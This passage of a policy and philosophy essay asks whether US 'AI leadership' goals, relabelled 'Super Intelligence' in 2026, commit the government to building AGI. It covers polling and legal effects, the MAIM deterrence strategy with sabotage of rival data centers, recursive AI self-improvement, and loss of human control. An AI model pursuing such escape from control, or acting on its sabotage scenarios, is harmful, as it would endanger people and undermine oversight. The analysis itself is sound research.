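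The site also applies the term to earlier orders. It counts Trump's "executive orders on Super Intelligence" across both his terms and summarizes them as running "From clearing barriers in January 2025 to frontier security in 2026". The January 2025 order is plainly order 14179. The site also features three orders from 2025, each of which was about AI in the original.

| Order | What the 2025 text concerned | How si.gov describes it |
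|---|---|---|
| Export order, July 23, 2025 | Promoting the export of the "American AI Technology Stack" | "The American SI Stack" |
| Data center order, July 23, 2025 | Faster federal permits for data centers | Faster permits for data centers "that power Super Intelligence" |
| Genesis Mission, November 24, 2025 | Speeding up scientific discovery with AI | The "flagship SI-for-Science initiative" |

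The export order supported general-purpose AI before the renaming, and it comes closer than most to describing a kind of system. In the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), Trump wrote that the United States must lead "in developing general-purpose and frontier AI capabilities" and must also get other countries to adopt American technology. AGI is supposed to be general-purpose, but ordinary chatbots are general-purpose too, and "frontier" is a comparative term like "most advanced".

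If the count covers both of Trump's terms, it presumably includes his February 2019 order, which predates ChatGPT. The new label is not good evidence that he was seeking machines smarter than people in 2019 or in January 2025.

A website can't legally widen an order. The 2025 orders keep their wording, and a court interpreting one would look at what the president signed. A description written in October 2026 also can't change what officials had in mind the year before. But the administration can adopt a new goal in 2026 and present it as the old one. The relabeled orders are therefore not new evidence about 2025, but they leave open whether the administration changed its mind afterward.

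### Whether a new word can make a new goal

One possible reading is that only the word changed. Trump had a policy of leading in AI, came to dislike the name "artificial intelligence", and now has a policy of leading in "Super Intelligence". The definition clause strongly supports this reading. If Trump had wanted to make superintelligence a national goal, he could have said so in the order. Instead, he used the existing definition of AI and asked for advice on a better one.

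His remarks mostly fit this reading. At the United Nations he began a sentence with "AI" and corrected himself to "super intelligence" halfway through, as if the two were names for the same thing. He has defended the new term as more accurate. On December 4, according to Giella, he again said that the technology was super rather than artificial, and that people were already calling it that. These claims are about today's technology, rather than a far more powerful machine that America has yet to build.

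The opposite reading is that a government can endorse something without defining it. Companies and voters who hear the president announce a race for "Super Intelligence" don't check the definition in section 9401(3) before they react, and they know, or soon learn, what people in the field mean by the term. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out the day after the speech that Trump was rebranding AI with an existing term of art. Blazakis goes further, arguing in Talking Points Memo that the change is about much more than the name because it puts Trump into the argument over whether AI will end in utopia or catastrophe.

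The order's purpose section gives this reading some support. In it, Trump wrote that today's frontier systems do much more than imitate human intelligence, and that their continuing improvement marks "a new era of Super Intelligence". So he chose the term because he thinks the systems are becoming more capable. He is obviously pleased about this, an attitude his earlier orders expressed only faintly.

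Still, the passage describes and welcomes a trend without setting a goal. The definition that follows also covers navigation apps and spam filters, which don't belong to a new era. When a legal text's introduction suggests one meaning for a term and its definition gives another, lawyers normally go by the definition. Voters don't have to do the same, but the convention matters for judging whether an official document committed the country to something.

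In early November, Trump declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and offered to work with states that wanted to expand the technology, as reported by Previty (2026), in *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*. This is the most quotable evidence of an endorsement, but it can't show whether he supports building machines that surpass people or just AI in general. He had ordered the government to stop using "artificial intelligence" and had called people who kept using the term the enemy, so he had left himself no other way to say he was in favor of AI. If he had meant "Super Intelligence" in its technical sense, the statement would be an unusually enthusiastic endorsement, but we would expect him to say the same thing even if he had never thought about machines that surpass people.

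The heading on si.gov has the same problem. The people who run the site are no longer allowed to write "artificial intelligence", so their use of "Super Intelligence" is weak evidence that their goals have changed.

One remark suggests that Trump has very powerful systems in mind at least some of the time. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said on December 4. "We have to be a little bit careful with that." People don't have that worry about simple tools such as spam filters. But the remark gives little support to the argument from leadership, because Trump was expressing a reservation about the quality that distinguishes superintelligence from ordinary AI.

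The order therefore did not make I. J. Good's kind of machine a national goal, and it did not change the meaning of the earlier orders. Still, a government determined to prevent superintelligence would hardly name its whole AI policy after it. An executive at Meta or OpenAI could reasonably infer from the events of September that the White House was friendly to the industry's ambitions and in no hurry to limit them. That indicates what the government will tolerate, but a government can be friendly to the industry without having any view on whether it should build superintelligence.

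### The cost to polls, bills and petitions

The renaming has made it harder to find out what people think about superintelligence. Until September 2026, a pollster who asked about superintelligence could assume that respondents who recognized the word understood it in roughly its technical sense. Now some will think of what the government calls "Super Intelligence", which includes ordinary chatbots.

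The new name could distort polls. Suppose that 600 people in a sample of 1,000 oppose building machines far smarter than humans, and that 300 of those 600 are happy with the AI they use now. A pollster asks whether they support "the development of super intelligence". If a third of those 300 think the question is about ordinary AI and say yes, measured opposition falls from 60 percent to 50 percent although nobody has changed their mind. The error could also go in the other direction if people who dislike Trump reject the term because they associate it with him. Pollsters can avoid most of this error by describing the machine instead of using the term.

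Bills have a similar problem, with higher stakes. Bernie Sanders presumably did not mean to include navigation apps when he called in December for a ban on superintelligence. But if a bill banned "super intelligence" without defining it, opponents could cite the federal definition and warn that the bill would outlaw medical software. The president's label doesn't bind Congress, and a court would probably recognize what the drafters intended, but the sponsor would still spend much of the debate explaining what the bill did not cover. If Congress adopted a proposal to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the statute itself, the confusion would become a real legal risk for any bill that used the term without its own definition.

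Some politicians have tried to keep the two meanings apart. The day after Trump signed his order, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for frontier models that were close to, or had reached, "the high bar of super intelligence". That usage would preserve a term for what Sanders wants to ban. If every AI system is called "Super Intelligence", legislators will need to agree on another term for a machine that surpasses people.

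Petitions about superintelligence are less likely to be misread if people signed them before the renaming, since the signatories meant what the word meant at the time. Organizers of new petitions will have to define it. Readers also need to check which meaning a company intends. In a recent essay, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, doubted that humanity could keep control over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. He was using the word in its technical sense, which is unrelated to the "SI" that schoolchildren are competing to use.

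If Atkins does make the term mandatory in company filings, investors will have the same difficulty. Meta, for example, has a division devoted to superintelligence. A shareholder couldn't tell from the term whether the company was trying to build a machine smarter than any human or a better system for placing advertisements, because both would be "Super Intelligence" under the federal definition.

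## Whether leading in AI requires building AGI or superintelligence

The second premise of the argument from leadership is that AI leadership includes or requires AGI or superintelligence. The official documents don't define leadership in terms of either, so a defender of the premise has to rely on what officials meant by winning or on how competition in AI works. These could give different answers. For example, an official might define winning as selling the most chips, but only a country with AGI might be able to keep doing that.

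### How officials have defined winning

At a conference in Washington in June 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's special adviser on AI, said that if American technology made up, say, 80 percent of the world's compute (the processing power that AI runs on) in five years, "that means that we won", as the trade publication MeriTalk reported. At another event, in Pittsburgh, he applied the same figure to American companies' share of the market. If the Chinese company Huawei had 80 percent instead, he said, "it means we did something very, very wrong", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*.

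The two measures differ slightly. A Brazilian data center running a Chinese model on American chips would count for the United States on compute but against it on models. But a country could reach 80 percent on either measure with systems well short of AGI.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, said in September 2025 that "the metric is market share", as quoted in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He suggested measuring it by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, although nobody has a good count for Chinese systems. The same week, he told another audience that the world should use American chips and models rather than Chinese ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). This matches the Action Plan's claim that the country with the largest ecosystem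 will set the standards.

In August 2025, Sacks welcomed the fact that no single model had pulled ahead, calling the situation "Goldilocks" because five major American companies were competing at the frontier (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). This suggests he did not think one decisive breakthrough would determine who won the race.

Officials have not always judged AI leadership by market share, however. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the first Chinese model to top the Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models by how well they build the visible parts of websites and apps. The next day Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race", and blamed American restrictions on AI, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Kimi K3 can't have taken much of the market in one day, so either Sacks saw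 the ranking as an early sign of lost sales, or he also thinks that leading means having the best models.

Trump made an even broader promise when he presented the Action Plan, saying that the United States would "do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence" (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2025, *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*). If leading requires AGI, the promise might seem to cover building it, so its scope depends largely on what kind of leadership he meant.

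### Five meanings of leadership

**Market share.** A country leads in this sense if most of the world's customers use its chips and models. It can do so without AGI as long as nobody else is selling AGI. Customers also care about price and whether they can run a model on their own machines. Kimi K3 cost roughly 40 percent less than its American competitors, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone could download it. An American company could lose a lot of business to a model like that even if neither company had AGI.

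If leading in AI means using it most widely across the economy, the winner is the country whose businesses, hospitals and farms get the most out of it. That country might not have to build the models. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told the Senate about an estimate that 93 percent of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad (*National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding, 2023).

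In one sense, a country leads in AI if it has the best models, meaning that its top systems beat everyone else's on tests that people trust. It can do so without AGI only as long as no rival has AGI.

**Military advantage.** *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" is the ability to subdue an enemy without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with better drones or a cyberweapon that could wreck the enemy's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would leave rivals at one country's mercy, perhaps because that country's AI could find all their hidden missile launchers and submarines. A country might achieve subnuclear dominance with specialized systems, but a strategic monopoly would probably require something close to superintelligence.

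Leading in AI can mean setting the standards that other countries follow. Sacks thinks of this as other countries building to American specifications because American products are so widely used. Biden's idea of leadership included other countries adopting American rules for testing or safety. A country could lead in this second way by persuading all the others not to build superintelligence.

Of these, only a strategic monopoly includes AGI in the definition of leading. Leadership might still require AGI in practice.

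### Why staying first might require AGI

Suppose that American companies have the best models, and that Chinese companies are six months behind and improving just as fast. If the American companies stop, the Chinese companies will catch up in six months and be ahead in seven. To stay first, the American companies have to keep building better models for as long as their competitors keep improving. If progress continues for long enough, one of these models will be AGI, and a later one may be superintelligent.

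This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on anyone wanting AGI for its own sake, but it assumes that the rivals will keep going. Goldman (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, describes the same assumption among people who want AI to develop as fast as possible. They say that *if* superintelligence is inevitable, the United States had better get there before China. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that talk of AGI makes the race look inevitable when it isn't, because each company can say that if it doesn't build AGI, another will.

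A stronger argument is that the first country to build AGI or superintelligence would win all the other contests too. Hendrycks and his coauthors describe how this might happen, using the example of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. The copies design a better generation of AI, which designs the next. They call this an "intelligence recursion", a term they reserve for research that AI does entirely by itself. Even if it made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year.

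A country with the only superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond. "Superintelligence Strategy" suggests that it might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". It would also have a vast supply of cheap skilled labor, because AI agents could do the work and the country would need only more chips to run more of them. Its market share would then matter little. If this is right, a government that wants any of the five senses of AI leadership can't let a rival be the only one to build superintelligence.

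But Hendrycks and his coauthors do not conclude that the United States should race to build superintelligence first. They think a bid for a monopoly would probably fail, because rivals would see it coming and sabotage it. A threatened country could bribe insiders to tamper with a model's training, attack data centers' cooling systems or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They expect the standoff to delay superintelligence, though they don't want it to last for decades.

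"Superintelligence Strategy" makes the best-known case that superintelligence would be decisive, but it also argues that a country should lead, for now, without trying to get it alone. It recommends that countries compete by making chips and drones and by putting AI to use. It says that "successful AI adoption will be a determining factor in national strength", and the Action Plan takes a similar view.

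### Whether the first AGI would be decisive

Critics have doubted both that the first superintelligence would give its owner so much power and that rivals would respond with sabotage. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the size of the lead matters, so reaching superintelligence a week before China would not make the United States supreme. If Chinese systems were always nearly as good, China would remain a great power. Delaney also doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable every nuclear weapon a rival has, and argues that a few dozen surviving warheads would deter most governments.

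Delaney puts rough numbers on the MAIM argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would sabotage the American project and delay it by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The product is about 25 percent. These figures are guesses, but they show that someone can take the danger of a decisive lead seriously and still think sabotage probably won't prevent one.

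Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a country may need to be many levels of capability ahead of its rivals to dominate them, for example at level 30 while they are at level 15. People who favor racing seem to assume that, at some point, a lead of one level would be enough. A larger lead would be hard to build because catching up is easier than pushing forward and because rivals can steal. A spy who copied a finished model could quickly wipe out years of work. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level would keep out the most capable states.

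In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that we can infer little from the present gap between the United States and China. The two may be only months apart today, but once AI research runs at machine speed, a lead of months could become enormous. This seems right but incomplete. In answering the worry that a recursion would be too fast for anyone to react to, they say that most projections have it taking months to years, which would also give a rival time to steal the model or start a recursion of its own.

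Both sides also accept that an AI system gives a country a decisive advantage only if the country controls it. A government that built superintelligence and then lost control of it would not be leading in AI. Hendrycks and his coauthors think loss of control would be the most likely result if anyone launched a full-speed recursion with today's safeguards.

Nobody knows how large a lead in AI would be decisive. The intelligence explosion I. J. Good described, in which machines design ever better machines, has never happened, so there is no past case to study. A government could reasonably worry about one even if it thought it fairly unlikely. The claim that leadership requires being first to AGI is therefore plausible for military power if such an explosion happens, but much weaker as a general claim about leadership.

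### The case for spreading the technology

In South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding says that many people in American national security circles believe in an "innovation sprint" toward AGI. He thinks the United States is preparing for the wrong race, and that a "diffusion marathon," in which countries spread AI through their economies over decades, will decide which country is more powerful.

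In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), an interview, Ding says that the countries that led past industrial revolutions adopted general-purpose technologies, the kind that can change almost every industry, across the whole economy. They did not necessarily monopolize the new inventions. Electricity took about four decades from the first dynamo to raise American productivity, partly because people also had to invent things like steam turbines. The Soviet Union also innovated in electricity, but the United States got more use out of it.

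Ding's Senate testimony applied this to China. He sorted the indicators in a global innovation index into those that measure invention, such as research spending by top companies, and those that measure the spread of technology, such as links between universities and businesses. On invention, China's average rank was 13.8 and America's was 11.9. On spreading technology, China's was 47.2 and America's was 26.9. The numbers are from 2020, but they show that countries with similar ranks for invention can differ widely in how well they spread technology.

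If Ding is right, a country could lead for a generation with AI that fell short of AGI, as long as it trained enough ordinary engineers and got small companies to use what they built. It could also build AGI first and still fall behind. Hendrycks and his coauthors give the example of tanks, which Britain introduced in the First World War and Germany used better in the Second.

Ding's argument has two weak points. First, he told the senators that it was mainly about economic growth, and that invention may matter more for military power. Second, he expects AI to spread slowly because companies need skilled people to adapt it, but AGI, unlike electricity, could do much of those people's work. It might therefore spread in a few years instead of forty. It would still need power stations, factories and permission from regulators, and even if a superintelligence planned a missile defense, someone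 would have to build the missiles. The history of electricity is therefore a doubtful guide to AGI, although it is a good guide to AI that people have to deploy themselves.

Ding also told the Senate in 2023 that China was years behind in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and that America's lead should last. Kimi K3 suggests that he was too confident. But his mistake hardly strengthens the case for sprinting, because if a follower can close a gap of years by 2026, being first is worth less than supporters of a sprint think.

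### What China is racing for

The argument that America must build AGI to stay ahead is much stronger if China is trying to build it. Most researchers who have studied the question doubt that AGI is the Chinese government's main aim. In a 2025 study cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investment supported the view that it was racing to AGI. *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that China is running "a different kind of race", for the spread of AI. Delaney writes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence.

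Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and deny that anyone was in a real race to AGI in mid-2025. They point to governments' relatively low spending on the most advanced systems, the continued movement of researchers between countries, and the many companies that gave their best models away. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies, which have a stake in the idea of a race, promoted it in newspaper ads, industry papers and congressional hearings.

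None of this proves that China will stay out of a race. Its government still has a 2030 goal for AI innovation, and it could have secret programs. A government's aims also matter less if its companies build AGI anyway. Moonshot built a model at or near the frontier, and the next few improvements could move it toward AGI whether or not officials in Beijing planned it. If the American government announced that it was racing, China might well join in.

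### Stopping together and stopping alone

Suppose one country has the best general models in the world. Its top model scores 80 on some broad test, its closest rival's scores 70, and superintelligence begins at 100. Both countries' top scores rise by ten points a year.

In the first case, every country stops where it is. The leader keeps its ten-point advantage as long as the others honor the arrangement. It can sell more, spread AI through its economy and write the standards, and no rival gains a strategic monopoly. It doesn't need superintelligence to lead in every sense that was open to it.

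If the countries agree on a ceiling of 90 instead of a freeze, both reach it within two years, and the leader's models are no longer better than its rival's. The leader then has to compete on price, chips and how well its businesses use AI. A leader that cares about rankings would prefer the freeze, and its rival would prefer the ceiling.

In the second case, the leader stops alone at 80. Its rival catches up after one year and has superintelligence after three. The country that stopped has lost the contest for the best models. It will probably lose customers too, though more slowly, because companies take time to change suppliers. It could still do well at adopting AI if the rival is willing to sell to it. Its safety depends on how decisive an advantage superintelligence turns out to be, and the country would learn that only after its rival had built it.

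Both in the freeze and when it stopped alone, the leader stopped at 80 with the best models in the world. The outcomes differed only because of its rival's choice. Whether leadership in the best models requires superintelligence therefore depends on whether a rival is going to build it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use game theory to ask what a country should do when it can't be sure what its rival will do. The table gives their payoffs for one of two countries, where a higher number is better. The first column of numbers shows the payoffs as people who favor racing see them. The next adds the danger that a race leads to war or to AI that nobody controls, and the last adds doubts that the winner would dominate.

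| What happens | Case for racing | With the dangers added | With doubts about dominance added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first column shows a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, racing gives 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, racing gives 2 instead of 0. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

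In the last column, racing and holding back both give 3 if the rival holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but in their table it never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races. A nervous government could therefore still choose to race.

Their case therefore depends on the assumption, which isn't in the table, that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival has a 90 percent chance of racing if the country races, and a 50 percent chance if it doesn't. On the last column's numbers, racing is worth 1.2 on average and holding back is worth 1.5. But if holding back only lowers the rival's chance of racing to 70 percent, holding back is worth 0.9, and racing is better. This is just an illustration, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the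 order of the payoffs means much. They also admit that 1 may be too high a payoff if both race, because human extinction could be worse than domination by a rival.

Much depends on whether a country can influence its rivals and check what they are doing. Hendrycks and his coauthors think that a treaty without verification would be useless, since each side would assume the other was cheating. But when a government says it has to build superintelligence because others will, it is making a prediction that its own behavior could help fulfill.

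### Whether "leading AI" and AGI are still different things

All this assumes we can tell the best AI from AGI, which was easier when the best AI was an error-prone chatbot. By March 2025, according to Hendrycks and his coauthors, some leading models with their safeguards removed already beat experts on many virology tests, and AI was about as accurate as the best human forecasters on some kinds of questions. Since then OpenAI has announced its automated research intern, and Daniela Amodei's view that today's models are already a kind of AGI is no longer eccentric.

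Whether she is right depends on the definition of AGI. One can reasonably argue that today's best models meet Google DeepMind's, which covers only "most" cognitive tasks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's is far more demanding, because it requires a system to be at least as good as the most competent humans in *every* cognitive domain. The rankings that officials watch don't settle the question, because they compare models with each other. Kimi K3's first place in a coding contest showed that it was better than its competitors at that task, but not how good any of them were.

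If the best models are AGI by the looser definition, then the country with the best models has AGI, and the second premise is true for that kind of AGI. This gives the argument from leadership only limited support. The premise would be true because of the state of the technology in 2026, and it would not extend to superintelligence. An official who called for the best models in 2019 was asking for something far less capable.

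The threshold for AGI may be too blurred to be much use to governments. Hendrycks and Khoja, who want states to threaten sabotage against dangerous projects, dismiss "AGI" as too vacuous a threshold for such a threat. They prefer to draw the line at recursion, in which AI systems develop more advanced AI. Because that line depends on how AI is developed rather than how it scores on a test, a country could have the best models in the world without crossing it, as long as its rivals didn't cross it either.

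## Whether backing a goal also backs the means to it

The third premise of the argument from leadership is that anyone who endorses a goal also endorses whatever the goal includes or requires. On this premise, if leadership requires AGI, then officials who asked for leadership also asked for AGI, even if no official document uses the term.

Backing a goal sometimes obviously includes backing the means to it. A woman who asks a friend to drive her to the airport has also agreed to his starting the engine. But someone who votes for cheaper electricity hasn't approved of flooding the valley where she lives, even if a dam there turns out to be the only way to get it. So the premise isn't true of every goal and every means, and we need to know whether building AGI is more like starting the engine or flooding the valley.

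### Approval under a description

Philosophers have studied this problem most closely in the case of consent. Consent differs somewhat from endorsement, since a patient can consent to an operation she dreads. But people consent to an act "under a certain description", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, and the same is true of approval. Oedipus, for example, wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, but he did not want to marry his mother.

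In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people consent to rather little, because someone who consents to a proposal does not automatically consent to its logical implications, its effects or its more specific details. For example, a patient who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean hasn't consented to receiving the bad news.

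O'Neill's best example is about parts rather than effects. At Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, some parents had consented to the removal of tissue from their children's bodies, and later objected that they had never consented to the removal of organs. Organs are made of tissue, but in *Some limits of informed consent* O'Neill thought the parents were right as a point of logic. If so, the premise can fail for what a goal includes as well as for what it requires. Even if leadership requires AGI, a person can approve of leadership without approving of AGI, because she may not believe that leadership requires it.

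The patients and parents in O'Neill's examples, though, either miss a connection or haven't been told about it. She shows that approving of one thing doesn't automatically mean approving of another connected to it. She doesn't show that officials who see the connection can approve of one and still deny approving of the other.

Approval can also be read too narrowly. Neil Manson's *The Scope of Consent* (2018) describes a patient who lets a clinician take her blood with a syringe that, unknown to her, comes from Scotland. She can't have agreed to the syringe being Scottish, but she has permitted the clinician to use it. Manson concludes that people can permit an action without agreeing to every feature of it. What they permit still has limits. Someone who gives a blood sample to a research bank permits many experiments she will never hear about, but not the sale of her data to an insurance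 company.

This helps a defender of the premise only a little. A government that gives an AI company a research grant may well permit experiments that nobody in the government has imagined. But the premise is about endorsement, which is closer to what Manson calls agreeing, and he thinks people can't agree to something they don't know about.

### Intentions, words and evidence

If approval covers more than its literal wording but less than everything that follows from it, something must determine what it covers. Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* (2021) defines the scope of someone's consent as the range of actions they permit by giving it. Woodard's review of the book sets out the three accounts of scope that Dougherty compares, using the example of a woman who lets a friend stay in her summer house when he wants to bring his dog.

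On the first account, whether the dog may come depends only on whether she meant to allow it, even if she never said so. This account rests on the view that consent is an attitude that nobody has to express, which Alexander, Hurd and Westen defend in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*. The second account also requires that her friend correctly understood that she meant to allow the dog.

Dougherty rejects both. If Woodard tells a friend "Please, bring your dog!" and wrongly believes that his Labrador is a golden retriever, he does nothing wrong by bringing it, even though she never intended to admit a Labrador. Dougherty therefore thinks that an action is within the scope of her consent if the evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that she meant to cover it. This includes evidence her friend already has and evidence he has a duty to get, for instance by asking her. How much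 evidence is enough depends partly on what would happen if he got it wrong.

Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, objects that this confuses whether someone has consented with whether the other person should check. If a neighbor asks to use his yard and a passing train drowns out his answer, he may well have consented, even though the neighbor ought to check. On Dougherty's view, the neighbor doesn't yet have consent. Ichikawa seems right about this, but both agree that the neighbor should check.

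For AGI, these accounts give different answers only if officials privately hoped for it all along. What officials have written and said is mostly evidence against reading "AI leadership" as a request for AGI, and a company that wanted to rely on official approval could easily have got better evidence by asking. If officials did privately hope for AGI, they meant to include it, which would be enough on the first account. But it would be strange to claim *democratic* approval based on a hope that officials kept to themselves.

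Dougherty offers a way to avoid talking about descriptions. In *The Permissive Intention Principle*, he suggests that a person's intention divides possible actions into those she means to permit and those she doesn't. On this account, an official who wants America to lead would presumably accept a future in which American companies sell most of the world's chips. But if she has never considered a future in which one of them builds superintelligence, she hasn't put that future in either group.

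### Willing the end and willing the means

The best defense of the premise is Kant's principle that whoever wills an end also wills the means she knows to be necessary for it, so far as she is rational. A student who says she is determined to become a surgeon but refuses to apply to medical school, which she knows is required, is either confused or not really determined. A politician seems to be in the same position if she says that America must lead in AI and believes that only AGI will keep it in the lead, but insists that she has never supported AGI. O'Neill's argument doesn't help her, since she sees the connection.

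I think "committed" is the right word for the politician's position, but being committed to something is different from having endorsed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways out of this kind of incoherence. She could decide to support AGI, stop insisting on leadership, or give up her belief that leadership requires AGI. The third looks suspicious if her only reason is that she dislikes AGI. But the second is respectable, and people often give up a goal when they learn what it would require. The principle shows that she has to choose one of the three, but the premise assumes she has already chosen to support AGI.

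Even the commitment depends on three conditions.

**The means must be necessary.** Someone who wants to get from London to Paris isn't committed to flying, because she can take the train. Whether building AGI is necessary for leadership depends largely on what rivals do. As long as a verified agreement with China might preserve the American lead, building AGI is one of several possible means.

**The official must know that the means is necessary.** Knowing that it exists or that others are pursuing it isn't enough. She may have read that OpenAI expects to build superintelligence and still think the country can lead by selling chips and getting hospitals to use AI. She would be committed to AGI only if she believed that this strategy would fail.

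**The means must not be objectionable in themselves.** The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) points out that one ought not to take means that would be "wicked or crazy" to take. If a man can save his restaurant only by burning it down for the insurance money, he should let it fail. His sincere wish to save it gives us no reason to think he approves of arson.

The last condition separates AGI from superintelligence. An official might reasonably accept a system about as capable as an office worker, provided that people can correct it and the government has a plan for the workers it replaces. The objection to superintelligence is that it might escape human control and even kill everyone. Defenders may be right that this risk is small or that engineers can manage it, but they then have to argue for superintelligence on its merits, because the official goal can't settle what is the most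 disputed part of the question.

Some officials may meet all three conditions. One might believe that China is close to superintelligence, that matching it is the only way to stay ahead, and that the danger is tolerable. If she still demands leadership after thinking this through, it is fair to say that she supports building superintelligence. That conclusion depends on her beliefs, though, because the phrase "AI leadership" doesn't by itself imply such support.

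### What an agent may do without asking

Lawyers face a practical version of the same problem whenever one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal). Section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, sets out the rule (reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency*). An agent may do what her principal has told her to do, along with "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as she reasonably understands them. Lawyers call the authority to do these further acts implied authority.

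Someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline at the principal's expense, but not a games console. An auctioneer may accept bids. Open Casebook also asks whether telling a mechanic to fix a car's brakes would authorize the mechanic to open a research laboratory and develop new braking technology. It clearly would not, even if the laboratory might eventually produce excellent brakes.

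The closest thing in law to the premise that backing a goal also backs the means is the rule of implied authority in agency law. According to a comment on the rule, quoted in the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018), it is "natural to assume" that a person who wishes something done also wishes the incidental steps. The principal doesn't have to have thought of each step. If American officials had hired a company to keep the country ahead in AI, the company could argue that it had implied authority to buy chips, hire researchers and train a better model than last year's.

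But courts have traditionally refused to extend this authority to extraordinary acts, even useful ones. Justice Neil Gorsuch collected examples in his concurring opinion in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about tariffs. In 1841 an English court decided that the manager of a mine had no authority to borrow money on the owners' credit, even in an emergency, because this was not the usual way of running a mine. In 1870 a Missouri court held that a power to sell casks of whiskey did not include a power to guarantee buyers that the casks would not later be seized.

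The mine case is a particular problem for the premise because the court required the owners' express agreement to borrowing, even though borrowing may have been the only way to keep the mine going. On this approach, an instruction to lead in AI would not cover building AGI merely because AGI was necessary for leadership.

### Major questions

A stricter rule applies to presidents and federal agencies. Under the major questions doctrine, an official who claims a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency relied on a statute that let it determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Supreme Court held that this did not authorize the agency to move the whole country away from coal. Closing coal plants would have reduced emissions, which was the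 statute's goal, but the justices thought Congress would have granted such a large power explicitly if it had meant to grant it.

Trump had imposed tariffs on nearly all imports under a 1977 statute that lets a president "regulate" importation in an emergency. In *Learning Resources* (February 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the statute did not authorize tariffs. Of the six, only Chief Justice John Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now "appears more tenuous". That may be so, but the three dissenters also accepted the doctrine. They thought the statute was clear enough to satisfy it, or that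 it shouldn't apply to foreign affairs.

All six justices in the majority accepted that a tax can be a means of regulating something, but denied that a power to regulate therefore includes a power to tax. This is the part of the ruling that bears most directly on the premise. Roberts, writing for three justices, also observed that when Congress has given presidents power over tariffs, it has used words such as "duty" and set limits. One could similarly observe that Congress knew the term "AGI" when it passed its AI statute, but used it only to ask a committee for advice.

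Barrett and Gorsuch disagree about the reason for the doctrine, and how far it applies outside the courts depends on that reason. Barrett thinks it reflects the way people ordinarily talk. In one of her examples, reported by KRDO, a grocer who usually keeps 200 apples in stock tells a clerk to buy more. The clerk should know that this doesn't cover 1,000 apples, because the grocer would have been more direct if she had wanted that many. In another, a parent gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun, and she takes them to an amusement park for two days.

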